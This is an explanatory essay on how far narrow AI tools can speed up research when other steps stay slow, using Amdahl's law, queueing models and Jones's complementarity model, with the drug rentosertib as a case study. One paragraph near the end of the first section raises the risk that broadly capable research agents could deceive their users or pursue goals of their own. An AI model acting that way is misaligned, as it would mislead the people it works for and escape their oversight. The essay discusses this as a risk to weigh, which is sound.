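# How much narrow AI tools can speed up research when other steps stay slow

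## The argument and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now do certain steps of research far faster than people can, such as predicting the shape of a protein, searching for a mathematical proof or sifting millions of molecules for the few worth testing. How much they speed up research as a whole also depends on the steps they don't do, such as choosing the problem, running experiments, recruiting patients and coordinating people. Economists and scientists often approach this question through Amdahl's law, a rule about computers that goes back to a 1967 paper by Gene Amdahl. As Semiconductor Engineering's *Amdahl Limits On AI* explains, the part of a task that cannot benefit from an improvement always limits the speedup of the whole. In research, the rule implies that one very fast tool can raise the rate of results only so far. A stronger argument is that, because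 of this limit, a very large speedup of science would require AI systems that can do most kinds of research work.

### One drug, from target to trial

The drug rentosertib illustrates how many kinds of work a single result takes. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine developed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that progressively scars the lungs. People chose the disease because few treatments existed. They then needed a target, a protein whose activity a drug might change to slow the scarring. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company's software, PandaOmics, found one. The software combined molecular data from patients' tissue with maps of known biological interactions and the text of papers, grant applications and trial records, and it returned a ranked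 list of genes. The researchers chose to favour one class of protein and, within it, new targets that a small molecule could plausibly block. TNIK, an enzyme that nobody had studied as a target in IPF, ranked first.

A second AI system, Chemistry42, designed molecules to block TNIK. It used crystal structures of the enzyme from earlier experiments, so a tool for predicting protein structures would not have helped this project much. Chemists synthesised some of the designs and tested them on the enzyme. The first rounds produced molecules that bound TNIK tightly but would have made poor drugs because they dissolved badly, broke down quickly in liver preparations, and interfered with enzymes that process other drugs. Further rounds of redesign and testing, known as lead optimisation, yielded rentosertib, which the team also tested in mice and rats. Getting from target to candidate drug took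 roughly 18 months.

A phase I trial then checked the drug's safety in 78 healthy participants. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account, describes the phase IIa trial, a first small test in patients. Enrolling 71 patients at 22 sites in China took nine months from June 2023, and the last patient finished in August 2024, so testing a 12-week treatment took about 14 months. Patients who took 60 mg once a day could on average force 98.4 mL more air out of their lungs at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could force out 20.3 mL less. Each of these two groups had fewer than 20 patients.

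Regulators want a larger trial than that before they approve a drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the start of phase III in July 2026, with a plan for 320 patients to take rentosertib or a placebo for 52 weeks. McTiernan (2026) reports in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* that 47 centres are participating, all in China. Insilico Medicine (2026) later announced that the first patient had received a dose by 9 September. The trial therefore cannot finish before about September 2027, more than four years after the phase IIa trial began, and regulators must then review the data.

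Insilico Medicine says early drug discovery usually takes two and a half to four years. By the company's own comparison, its methods saved one to two and a half years in a drug development process that can take more than a decade.

### Narrow tools and broadly capable agents

PandaOmics and Chemistry42 are *narrow component tools*, AI systems built to do one kind of research step. Much of the debate about AI and the speed of research is about three kinds of tool.

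A structure-prediction system such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes in a protein's amino acid sequence, along with similar sequences from related proteins. It outputs three-dimensional coordinates for every atom heavier than hydrogen, as the review *Mathematical and Computational Models of Biochemical Reactions and Cell Signaling* describes. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, written by AlphaFold's developers, says that determining one structure by experiment takes months to years.

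Proving a mathematical statement is a separate task from choosing one worth proving. A proof-search system takes a statement written in a formal language and, when it succeeds, produces a proof that software can check. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, AlphaProof, in which a neural network suggests the next logical steps, a search procedure tries them, and the proof assistant Lean verifies the result.

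A screening system uses a description of the target to narrow a library of molecules to a shortlist. In *Identification of potent high-affinity secondary nucleation inhibitors of Aβ42 aggregation*, Brezinova, Brotzakis and colleagues (2025) searched 539 million compounds for ones that might slow the clumping of a protein fragment involved in Alzheimer's disease. Their software and a series of filters cut the library to 59 compounds. The team could buy 35 of these, and 19 worked in a laboratory test.

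Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, uses "narrow" in much the same sense to describe AlphaFold 2, the version released in 2021, and contrasts that tool with general ones such as large language models. "Narrow" refers to a tool's range, so a narrow tool may still outperform every human expert at its one step.

A *broadly capable agent* is an AI system that can plan and carry out most kinds of research step, and can move between them without anyone telling it how. To develop a treatment for IPF, such a system would pick a target, work out why the first molecules failed, redesign them, commission the animal studies and draft the trial protocol. Hubert and colleagues call AlphaProof an agent because it learns by trial and error, but it does only one kind of step, so it is a narrow component tool. Several narrow tools used in sequence are also not a broadly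 capable agent if people decide what passes from one to the next, as Insilico's researchers did.

### The argument, premise by premise

The *remaining steps* are the parts of a research process that a tool does not speed up. For Chemistry42, they include synthesizing the molecules it designs, testing them in animals and running every human trial. The *overall speedup* is the rate of finished results with the tool divided by the rate without it. The *ceiling* is what the overall speedup would be if the tool did its own step instantly.

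The argument also needs a standard for "very large". The economist Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, sets it at a tenfold rise in the rate of progress on some outcome, such as productivity in an industry or survival with a particular disease. Such a rise is a *transformative speedup*. The figure draws on the industrial revolution, which raised economic growth to roughly 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. Because the measure applies to one outcome at a time, one field could cross the threshold while others stay far below it.

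With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. A research result requires several different kinds of step.
2. A narrow component tool speeds up one of them.
3. The remaining steps take a substantial share of the time.
4. Therefore the overall speedup from such a tool has a ceiling, however fast the tool becomes.
5. A transformative speedup lies above that ceiling.
6. Only broadly capable agents could speed up the remaining steps.
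7. Therefore a transformative speedup requires broadly capable agents.

Few people would dispute the first premise, and it holds well outside medicine. Jones gives the example of an economist working with US administrative data, who has to think of a question, get the Census Bureau's approval, travel to a secure data centre, learn how the databases are organised, write the code, and clear the findings through a disclosure process before publishing them. Such a project can be divided into more or fewer steps, but the argument depends on how much of the total the tool's step takes up.

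Premise 3 therefore needs a figure before premise 5 can follow from it. If the steps come one after another, even a tool that reduces its own step to nothing can make a project ten times as fast only if the other steps take no more than a tenth of the original total time. Drug development is far from meeting that condition. On Insilico's figures, early discovery takes two and a half to four years. If AI reduced all of that to zero in a ten-year project, six to seven and a half years would remain, so the project would run at most about 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast.

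### The view of a working biologist

In the 2026 essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman argues, without a formal model, that there is a ceiling on how much AI can speed up research. The essay responds to the publication in *Nature* of two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse. Both generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse data, and they did in hours what would typically take a research team weeks or months. Blekhman accepts that this work is useful but argues that other steps set the pace of most research. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and for some disease models researchers must then wait for the animals to age. Recruiting participants for a clinical study takes years. Ethics committees, data-use agreements,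 visas and peer review add further delays.

Blekhman then calculates that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's timeline, doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. A 100-week project would still take a little over 95 weeks.

The 5% is an illustration, and the essay doesn't measure the actual shares for any project. The delays it lists also can't simply be added up, because a laboratory can write its next grant application while its mice are breeding and usually has several projects under way at once. The list does show that many of the slow steps have little to do with thinking speed. The engineer Duraisamy (2025) reaches a similar view from outside biology in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, with examples such as $10 billion telescopes and the safety certification of aircraft.

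Some survey evidence fits this argument. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) discusses a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech that included a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Respondents reported saving about seven hours a week with AI, and nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. These are the researchers' own estimates, and a backlog does not directly measure output. But a growing backlog is what one would expect if AI had made it faster to generate hypotheses without speeding up the experiments that test them.

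### Two conclusions that can come apart

The ceiling in line 4 depends on the unstated assumption that the tool does not change the remaining steps. It might shorten them. Ren and colleagues point out that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in phase II trials years later, so a tool that chose better targets could spare developers whole trials. Counting only the hours spent choosing targets would miss that gain. A tool can also make a new result possible. Before their large search, Brezinova and colleagues had tried conventional software on about 1.9 million compounds and found no inhibitor. But a tool can also slow the remaining steps. The essay *How AI could slow scientific progress* argues that producing papers faster will make the delay worse, like adding lanes to a highway that leads to a toll booth. A ceiling calculated from time shares could therefore be too high or too low,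 though some ceiling exists wherever a tool leaves necessary work untouched.

The claim in line 7 that agents are needed is much bigger, and it depends mostly on premise 6. The ceiling on one narrow tool doesn't apply to twenty tools that each speed up a different step. Laboratory robots might handle synthesis and testing. Institutions might also change, and Blekhman recommends shorter grant cycles, quicker ethical review, shared facilities and a reformed system of peer review. The essay's main example is the San Francisco startup Capable, which announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six modules in its platform designs drugs with AI. Blekhman attributes the speed to an on-site animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. The 24 hours cover tests in cells and mice, not trials in patients, but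 the company sped up several of the other steps up to that point without a broadly capable agent. Blekhman thus accepts the ceiling but gives reasons to doubt premise 6.

Jones's model has the same gap. If bottlenecks are as strong as those in Amdahl's law, AI must take over about half of the tasks that human researchers now do before a tenfold speedup becomes possible, however well it does them. A single agent could cover that many tasks, but in principle so could a large collection of narrow tools.

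Premise 6 has some merit. Somebody has to choose the problem, interpret surprising results and decide which tool to use next, and if people keep doing this, their time becomes the bottleneck. Hiring more of them helps only to a point, because some work has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives the example of a robot factory, where no number of extra engineers could double productivity in ten minutes, since each improvement must be found, installed and tested before the next round. The same example is a reason not to expect too much of agents, since a 52-week trial would still take 52 weeks if an agent designed it. The claim in line 7 is only that agents are necessary, not that they would be enough.

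The difference between the two conclusions matters for AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Many people in the field think narrow tools are less able than agents to deceive their users or pursue goals of their own. A system that only returns atomic coordinates has little room to do either, while an agent that runs a research programme for months, with a budget and access to laboratories, has much more. If a transformative speedup requires broadly capable agents, a society that wants the speedup has to accept their risks. If the argument supports only a limit on how much each tool can speed up research, then narrow tools together with human researchers and faster institutions might deliver most of the benefit. Some safety proposals depend on this possibility.

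## Amdahl's law applied to a research project

Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers out of many processors working side by side. He reported that about 40% of the instructions a computer executed went on "data management housekeeping", and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping instructions seemed to have to run one after another, so extra processors could not share the work. A machine dedicated to a special purpose might halve the 40%, but Amdahl thought it highly improbable that anyone could cut it to a third of its size. Housekeeping alone would therefore limit a parallel machine to between five and seven times the speed of a sequential one. Amdahl concluded that faster parallel processing would achieve little unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. The paper contains no equations, but the formula now called Amdahl's law takes only a few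 lines to derive.

### From time shares to a speedup

Suppose a project takes a time T, and one step accounts for a share p of it. A tool makes that step s times as fast and leaves everything else as it was. The remaining steps still take (1 − p)T, and the step with the tool now takes pT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the overall speedup approaches its ceiling, 1/(1 − p). Amdahl's own figures fit this formula. If housekeeping takes 20% of the original time, the ceiling is 1/0.2, or 5. If it takes a third of 40%, or about 13.3%, the ceiling is 7.5.

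If working out a protein's structure takes 20 weeks of a 100-week research project, a tool that makes that step instant cuts the project to 80 weeks, an overall speedup of 1.25. A tool can provide most of this speedup without being instant. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, applies the same formula to chip design and calculates that making a 20% step 20 times as fast gives a speedup of 1.235. In the research project, a tool that fast would finish the structure work in one week, so making it even faster could save at most that week.

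In a 100-week project, tools that made 50 weeks of the work instant would double the overall speed. A tenfold speedup would require making at least 90 weeks of the work instant. If the tools only did those 90 weeks ten times as fast, the project would take 19 weeks, for an overall speedup of 5.3.

### Several tools at once

The law extends easily to improvements in several parts of a system, as the Spanish textbook *Evaluación y modelado del rendimiento de los sistemas informáticos* (2025) notes. If step i takes a share f_i of the original time and becomes s_i times as fast, then

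overall speedup = 1 / (f_1/s_1 + f_2/s_2 + ... + f_n/s_n)

where s_i is 1 for any step that no tool speeds up. The table applies this to the 100-week project, with invented figures for the other steps.

| Step | Weeks before | Times as fast | Weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Analysis and writing | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Experiments | 40 | 2 | 20 |
| Approvals | 10 | 1 | 10 |
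| Whole project | 100 | 2.4 | 41 |

Laboratory automation that only doubles the speed of experiments saves 20 weeks here, one more than the structure tool saves by being 20 times as fast. Alone, the tools would give speedups of about 1.23, 1.25 and 1.25, which multiply to 1.93. Together they give 2.44, because each week saved is a larger share of a project that is already shorter. This gives some support to the idea that a large collection of narrow tools could achieve what no single one can. However, a tenfold speedup would leave only 10 weeks for the whole project, and approvals alone take that long, so every other step would have to become instant.

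*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's formula to work that people do with AI agents. The agents take the place of processors and can divide the routine subtasks among themselves. The sequential part is the work that is new enough to require human thought. If that is a tenth of the total, the speedup can't exceed a factor of 10, however many agents there are. The paper's simulations show what this model implies under various settings, so they aren't evidence of how much of real research is novel in this sense.

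### Steps that overlap

The formula assumes that steps come one after another. When some steps run side by side, the length of a project depends on its *critical path*, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Suppose the 20 weeks of structure work happen while a colony of mice breeds for 30 weeks, and the next experiment needs both. Making the structure work instant would then save no time. If breeding took only 15 weeks, instant structure work would save five weeks. Wang describes the same effect in chip design, where a faster code generator makes no difference if its output was already waiting for a mandatory review.

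Overlap can also make a tool more valuable than the simple formula suggests. Suppose the project still contains 100 weeks of work, but 30 of them run alongside other steps, so it finishes in 70 weeks. If the 20 weeks of structure work are on the critical path, and removing them doesn't make another chain of steps the longest, the project finishes in 50 weeks. That is a speedup of 1.4, compared with 1.25 when the steps ran in sequence.

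The share p should therefore be a step's share of the critical path. This can differ from its share of the hours people work, so surveys of the time researchers save with AI are hard to convert into an overall speedup. If a researcher saves seven hours a week on reading, each week's saving may bring a result forward by seven hours, or not at all if the reading is not on the critical path.

### One project and a whole laboratory

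Amdahl's formula gives the change in *latency*, the time one project takes from start to finish. The pace of a whole field depends more on *throughput*, the number of projects finished per year. Little's law connects the two. As Little and Graves (2008) state it in *Little's Law*, the average number of items in a steady system equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each one spends there. It holds for any number of servers, whatever order they take the items in. Items in a steady system leave as fast as they arrive, so the law also holds with the rate at which projects finish in place of the arrival rate.

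If a laboratory keeps ten projects under way and each takes 100 weeks, or two years of 50 working weeks, it finishes five a year. A tool that produces structures instantly cuts each project to 80 weeks, or 1.6 years. If the laboratory still keeps ten projects under way, it now finishes 10/1.6, or 6.25, a year. Throughput and latency both improve by a factor of 1.25.

But if all the projects need the same animal facility, and it can handle only five a year, the laboratory still finishes five a year. If it keeps ten projects going, Little's law implies that each one still takes two years, so the 20 weeks saved on structures become 20 weeks of waiting for the facility. The laboratory could keep the shorter project time by running only eight projects at once, but it would still finish only five a year.

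The opposite can happen if structure work is the laboratory's bottleneck. A single specialist who needs 20 weeks per structure can complete 2.5 a year. If the rest of the laboratory can handle five projects a year, an instant tool doubles throughput, even though structure work takes only a fifth of the working time in each project. The ceiling of 1.25 applies to the speedup of a project that never has to wait for the specialist, not to the number of results the laboratory can finish in a year.

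*From Project to Process Management*, a study of product development, observes that projects in many organisations compete for the same people and equipment, although most planning tools treat each project as independent. A calculation based on a single project can therefore be badly wrong when applied to a whole laboratory or company.

### Queues before the slowest step

A tool that generates candidates faster than anyone can test them creates a queue. To avoid this, Wang says, the number of candidates arriving per week, multiplied by the average work each one needs and divided by the number of machines or people available to do it, must stay below one. With four candidates a week, a week of testing for each and five instruments, the result is 0.8. If an AI tool doubles the number of candidates, it becomes 1.6. Eight candidates then arrive each week but only five can be tested, so after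 50 weeks there are 150 in the queue and a new one must wait 30 weeks. Doubling the supply of candidates has raised the number tested by only a quarter, from four a week to five.

Waiting times grow well before a system reaches full capacity. According to Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012), when work varies a lot from one task to the next, 5% more work may take 100% longer. At a large pharmaceutical company described in the article, scientists waited three to four months for the results of animal tests that took little more than a week. The company judged its testing department on how fully it used its resources, so the department kept them almost fully occupied and a queue formed.

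At that company, most of the "animal testing" step was spent waiting. More testing capacity, or fewer projects competing for it, could have removed much of the delay without making any experiment faster. Zhou and Bertels make a similar argument about drug companies in *Improving R&D productivity requires a balanced approach*. Projects there often stand still while teams wait for managers to decide on resources or direction, so they recommend running fewer projects at once and simplifying decisions on the critical path. Publishing has queues too. Blekhman notes that just finding scientists willing to review a paper now takes months.

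A growing backlog doesn't always mean that the next step lacks capacity. Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News (2006) reported that the number of compounds in phase II trials had risen from 600 to 1,200 in ten years, while the number in phase III had stayed at around 400. A shortage of phase III capacity could produce these figures, but so could longer phase II trials or a higher failure rate in them, both of which the report cited as causes.

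### When people change the work

The share p describes a project before the tool arrived. Once a step becomes faster, people may reorganise the others around it. Wang gives a hypothetical chip project with 20 units of design time, 10 of coordination and 70 of checking. Making design 20 times as fast gives a speedup of 1.23. If the engineers could also reuse three-quarters of their earlier checks, with 4 units of extra record-keeping, the total would fall from 100 to 32.5 and the speedup would be 3.08. Most of that gain comes from having less checking to do. In another of Wang's cases, a change affects the whole design and no earlier check remains valid, so the record-keeping brings no benefit and the speedup is only 1.18.

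When a step becomes faster, people may also respond by doing more of it. Gustafson (1988) based an objection to Amdahl on this in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. Gustafson's group at Sandia National Laboratories ran three engineering simulations on a computer with 1,024 processors. Sequential work took up 0.4% to 0.8% of the time, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The group reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

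The difference is that Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed problem size, while engineers with a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem. They use a finer grid or more time steps, until the simulation again takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel work grows with the number of processors, but sequential work such as loading the program stays about the same. If sequential work takes a fraction u of the running time on N processors, a single processor would need u + (1 − u)N times as long for the same job. Gustafson calls this ratio the scaled speedup.

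Amdahl's and Gustafson's formulas give the same speedup if Amdahl's uses the sequential share of the running time on one processor and Gustafson's uses the share on multiple processors. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives the example of a run on ten processors that spends 60% of its time on sequential work. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6. The same job would therefore take 4.6 times as long on one processor, and sequential work would make up only 13% of that time. Amdahl's formula also gives 4.6 with the 13% share, but gives 1.6 if the 60% share is used instead.

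A team whose structure tool becomes 20 times as fast could still spend 20 weeks on structures and predict 20 times as many. At the old speed, this larger project would have taken 80 weeks for the other steps and 400 for structures. It now takes 100 weeks instead of 480, so the scaled speedup is 4.8. But the team still finishes one project in 100 weeks, and the larger project may not be worth 4.8 of the old ones.

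Gustafson's reply applies to research when more output from the fast step improves the result and the remaining steps don't grow along with it. Brezinova and colleagues' search for inhibitors of protein clumping comes close to meeting these conditions. Their large search covered about 280 times as many compounds as their earlier one, but left only 35 to test in the laboratory. The reply doesn't apply when every prediction needs its own experiment, because the slow work then grows as much as the fast work. It also doesn't help much when the goal is fixed, as with a trial that must follow 320 patients for a year.

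Even where the reply applies, the scaled speedup can overstate the benefit. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) notes that the work needed for many scientific problems grows faster than the problems themselves. If it grows with the square of the problem's size, a hundred times as much computing solves a problem only ten times as large. *The Novelty Bottleneck* describes a similar limit for AI agents: Gustafson's approach lets people tackle more routine problems in the same time, but it doesn't speed up work on a hard, novel problem.

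### Tools that raise the success rate

So far, we have assumed that every project ends in a usable result. When many attempts fail, a tool can speed up research by making success more likely, even if it doesn't shorten any step. If each attempt takes T years and a share r of attempts succeed, one success takes T/r project-years on average.

Suppose a drug project takes 10 years, 10% of projects succeed, and failed projects also run the full 10 years. Each success then takes an average of 100 project-years. A tool that cuts two years from every project reduces this to 80, a 1.25-fold improvement. A tool that saves no time but doubles the success rate to 20% reduces it to 50, a twofold improvement. The trials are as slow as before, but developers run half as many per successful drug, which also shortens any queue for trials.

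Raising the success rate from a starting value of r can cut the project-years needed per success by at most a factor of 1/r, since no success rate can exceed 100%. This limit doesn't depend on the share of time the tool's own step takes up. Starting from 10%, perfect selection would give a tenfold improvement. Gains from a higher success rate and from shorter attempts multiply. If each attempt took eight years instead of ten, a success rate of 80% would be enough to reach 10 project-years per success, the same tenfold improvement.

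Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, build this into a model of research. They treat scientific productivity as the product of a team's productivity at four tasks: generating questions, generating ideas, choosing designs to test, and testing them. In the design stage, if each test has a probability γ of success, a team needs 1/γ tests on average to find a design that works. Doubling γ halves the number of tests and doubles productivity, even if testing is no faster.

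In the model, a molecule that passes the test by binding to its target counts as a success. Whether such a molecule would succeed as a real drug depends on the test's *predictive validity*, meaning how well it predicts the outcome that matters, such as benefit to patients. A tool trained to find molecules that pass a poor test will raise the pass rate without raising the success rate by much.

Raising the success rate also has less of an advantage over saving time if failures end early, because the time saved is then a larger share of each failed attempt. Suppose that failed projects stop after five years and successful ones take ten. At a 10% success rate, nine failures and one success take 55 project-years. Doubling the success rate leaves four failures per success and reduces this to 30 project-years, an improvement of 1.83 times. Cutting two years from the start of every attempt instead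 reduces it to 35, an improvement of 1.57 times.

Analyses of drug discovery still tend to favour better selection. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021) concludes that clinical success rates matter more than speed or cost. Szalay, in a chapter for the OECD, calculates that reducing the failure rate by a fifth at every step, such as from 30% to 24%, would halve the total cost of a project. These improvements compound, so over eight steps at those rates, the share of candidates that survive them all would rise from about 6% to 11%. But in the earliest phases, Szalay finds that running fewer experiments matters more than lowering the failure rate.

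Better selection of this kind increases throughput but does not reduce latency. If the success rate rose from 10% to 20%, a company that started ten of the ten-year projects at once could expect two drugs instead of one, but it would still wait ten years for them.

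## How far research tasks can make up for one another

Amdahl's formula assumes that every result needs a fixed amount of each step, but researchers can often make up for less of one step with more or better work on another. Better predictions may let a chemist run fewer experiments, and a clever design can partly compensate for a small sample. How much a narrow tool can speed up research therefore depends on *complementarity*, the degree to which more output at one research task fails to make up for a shortage at another. Benjamin Jones represents complementarity as a single number, θ (theta), in the same model that gives the tenfold threshold for a transformative speedup.

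### One number for complementarity

The model treats research on some outcome as a range of tasks, each with its own output r. The rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of these outputs:

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The value of θ determines what kind of average this is. Suppose two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, and a tool raises the first task's output to 100. If θ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average, and progress rises to 50.5. As θ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is 10. If θ is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is 1.98 and stays below 2 however much the tool raises the first output. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the smaller of the two outputs, which is still 1.

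Jones considers only values of θ below zero. In that range, progress stops if any task has no output, and it remains limited even if output at some tasks is unlimited.

Machines do some of the tasks and people do the rest. "Machines" here includes microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. People could do any of the tasks, so a laboratory uses a machine for a task only if that costs less. The laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the most progress.

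### What better machines are worth

Let c be the cost of one unit of output at a task, and let b = θ/(θ − 1), which lies between 0 and 1 when θ is negative. Jones shows that when a laboratory divides its budget in the best way, progress per dollar is proportional to

(sum of c^b over all tasks)^(−1/b)

Each task's share of spending also equals its share of that sum. If machines become λ times as productive, each unit of their output costs 1/λ as much as before. Machine tasks made up a share s of the sum, and this part now shrinks to sλ^(−b). The rate of progress therefore rises by a factor of

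(1 − (1 − λ^(−b))s)^(−1/b)

Labour accounts for around two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones sets s at one-third. With θ = −1, b is 1/2, and infinitely good machines would speed up progress by a factor of (2/3)^(−2), or 2.25.

Even that overstates AI's effect, because much of the non-labour third of the budget goes on buildings, materials and laboratory equipment. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and the other half don't improve, an infinitely good AI affects a sixth of the budget and the factor drops to 1.44. This is far below the tenfold threshold but would still matter a great deal. If economic growth sped up by the same factor, it would rise from 1.8% a year to about 2.6%. Jones calculates that 150 years at 2.6% would make people roughly 50 times as rich as today.

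For small improvements, θ hardly matters. When s is one-third, machines that are 1% better raise the rate of progress by about a third of a percent, whatever the value of θ. If machines become ten times as good, the formula gives a rate of progress 1.68 times as high at θ = −1, compared with 1.43 times as θ approaches minus infinity and 2.15 times as θ approaches zero. The differences become large only when machines improve by much more than that or take over more of the work.

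### Amdahl's law as a limiting case

As θ goes to minus infinity, b approaches 1 and the formula becomes

1 / ((1 − s) + s/λ)

This is Amdahl's law, with machines' share of spending in place of the tool's share of time. In this case, every result needs its tasks in fixed proportions, and infinitely good machines speed up research by a factor of only 1.5.

Infinitely good machines need no money, so the laboratory can move their third of the budget to the other tasks, which raises output at each of those tasks by a factor of 1.5 whatever the value of θ. At θ = −1, the abundant machine output also makes up for some of the scarcity elsewhere, which multiplies the gain by another 1.5, for a total of 2.25. Under fixed proportions, the extra machine output has no use, so the total gain stays at 1.5.

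Jones places Amdahl's law at θ = −1 because a computer's speed is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts. This is correct if the resources at each task do not change. If a laboratory can move money between tasks, Amdahl's law corresponds to fixed proportions, so θ = −1 is a more optimistic assumption than Amdahl's law.

Replacing time shares with spending shares also changes what the formula measures. Jones's results describe progress per dollar, not how long a project takes. A ten-week wait for an ethics committee costs little, so it barely affects s, but it counts in full toward the project's duration.

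### How broad AI would have to be

Machines can also take over tasks that people now do. Suppose that people keep only a fraction ρ of their present tasks and that machines become infinitely good at all the others. The rate of progress then rises by a factor of

(ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b)

With s at one-third and θ = −1, Jones finds that machines can make progress at most 4 times as fast by taking over 25% of human tasks, and at most 225 times as fast by taking over 90%. To make progress 10 times as fast, they must take over about 53% of human tasks (ρ ≈ 0.47), compared with 85% under fixed proportions (ρ = 0.15).

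The table gives the same calculation for several values of θ. All the speedups are upper limits, since they assume infinitely good machines.

| θ | No human tasks taken over | 25% taken over | 90% taken over | Share needed for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1/2 | 3.4 | 8 | 3,375 | 30% |
| −1 | 2.25 | 4 | 225 | 53% |
| −2 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 58 | 68% |
| Minus infinity (fixed proportions) | 1.5 | 2 | 15 | 85% |

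In every row, perfecting the machines at their present tasks speeds up research by much less than a factor of ten. But the speedup from an AI that can do 90% of human tasks ranges from a factor of 15 to more than 3,000, so a forecast of very fast progress depends heavily on how far tasks can make up for one another, which few people have tried to measure.

The more tasks machines take over, the less their productivity has to rise to achieve the same gain. Jones assumes that machines do half of research tasks today. With θ = −1, the formula implies that a tenfold gain requires machines to become about 100 times as productive if people keep 40% of their present tasks, about 10 times if they keep 20%, and about 4.4 times if they keep none.

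Jones applies this to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is how Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described powerful AI. At θ = −1, millions of such geniuses would not produce a tenfold gain if more than half of human research tasks could not be done on a computer.

These figures assume that every machine task improves without limit, including the work of telescopes and centrifuges. Suppose instead that half of machine spending, a sixth of the budget, goes to equipment and buildings that AI can't improve. The breadth needed at θ = −1 then rises from 53% to 78% of human tasks. Under fixed proportions, no breadth is enough, because that sixth of the budget alone limits the gain to a factor of 6.

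All these multiples describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. The later rate depends on whether each advance makes the next one easier or harder. Jones cites evidence that the long-run effect would be smaller than the initial one, both for economic growth and for the steady improvement of computer chips known as Moore's law.

### Stages that multiply

The model by Agrawal and colleagues predicts a larger gain than any version of Jones's model. It multiplies together a team's productivity at each of four stages, so a tenfold gain at any one stage raises the product tenfold. In Jones's model, a tenfold gain in tasks that take a third of spending raises progress by a factor of only 2.15, even as θ approaches zero.

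The difference comes from the model's assumptions about the team. Suppose a team has a 50% chance each month of finding a good question and a 20% chance of then finding an idea worth pursuing. It needs 20 tests on average to find a design that works, and each scientist can do two tests a month, so it needs ten scientists to finish the tests within the month. The team produces 0.1 results a month, or 0.01 per scientist.

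A design tool now raises the success rate of each test from 5% to 50%. Two tests are enough, and one scientist can do both. That scientist produces 0.1 results a month, as the old team of ten did, so results per scientist rise tenfold. For the whole field to produce ten times as many results, each of the other nine scientists must work as a separate team and find questions and ideas as often as the old team did. This is possible in the model because the chance of finding a question doesn't depend on team size.

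If finding questions and ideas kept two more people busy, the tool would shrink the team from twelve people to three. Productivity would quadruple, which is what Amdahl's formula gives when testing is ten-twelfths of the work.

Gains in generating questions carry over fully to research output for another reason. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the team always has enough scientists to test an idea when one arrives, so in most months some of them have nothing to test and can take on the extra questions a tool supplies. In a laboratory where everyone is already busy, those questions would have to wait.

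The product's measures for questions, ideas and designs also have upper limits, because they are probabilities or depend on probabilities. Only the number of tests that a scientist can do per month has no such limit.

Agrawal and colleagues chose a simple form that fits standard models of economic growth, and they don't claim that real research works this smoothly. They warn that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time. Their model is most convincing for a tool that makes a whole attempt, with all the work that went into it, more likely to succeed. Jones's model is a better guide when each result needs a certain amount of work at many tasks and the tool speeds up some of that work.

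### What evidence could decide

The most direct test would be to give some research teams a much better tool for one task, leave other teams as they are, and compare their output. If productivities multiply, a team that becomes ten times as productive at one task should produce ten times as many results. If θ is well below zero, the gain should be much smaller and should depend on how much the team was spending on that task. The tool would have to be a very large improvement, because small improvements give similar results across Jones's range of θ.

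An experiment comparing teams with neither, one or both of two tools could also reveal θ. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, point out that automating one task changes the return to automating others. Suppose each tool makes a different quarter of the budget ten times as productive. Under fixed proportions, either tool alone gives a speedup of 1.29, and both together give 1.82, which is more than the product of the separate speedups, 1.66. If productivities multiply instead, the combined speedup should equal that product.

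Nobody seems to have run either experiment on real research. The main estimate of θ comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, which Jones describes in the 2025 paper. They studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found θ below zero in all of them, with a median of about −1. But they measured how the contributions of different people on a team combine. A weak colleague may hold back a strong one more, or less, than slow experiments hold back a fast computer, so the estimate may not apply to machines.

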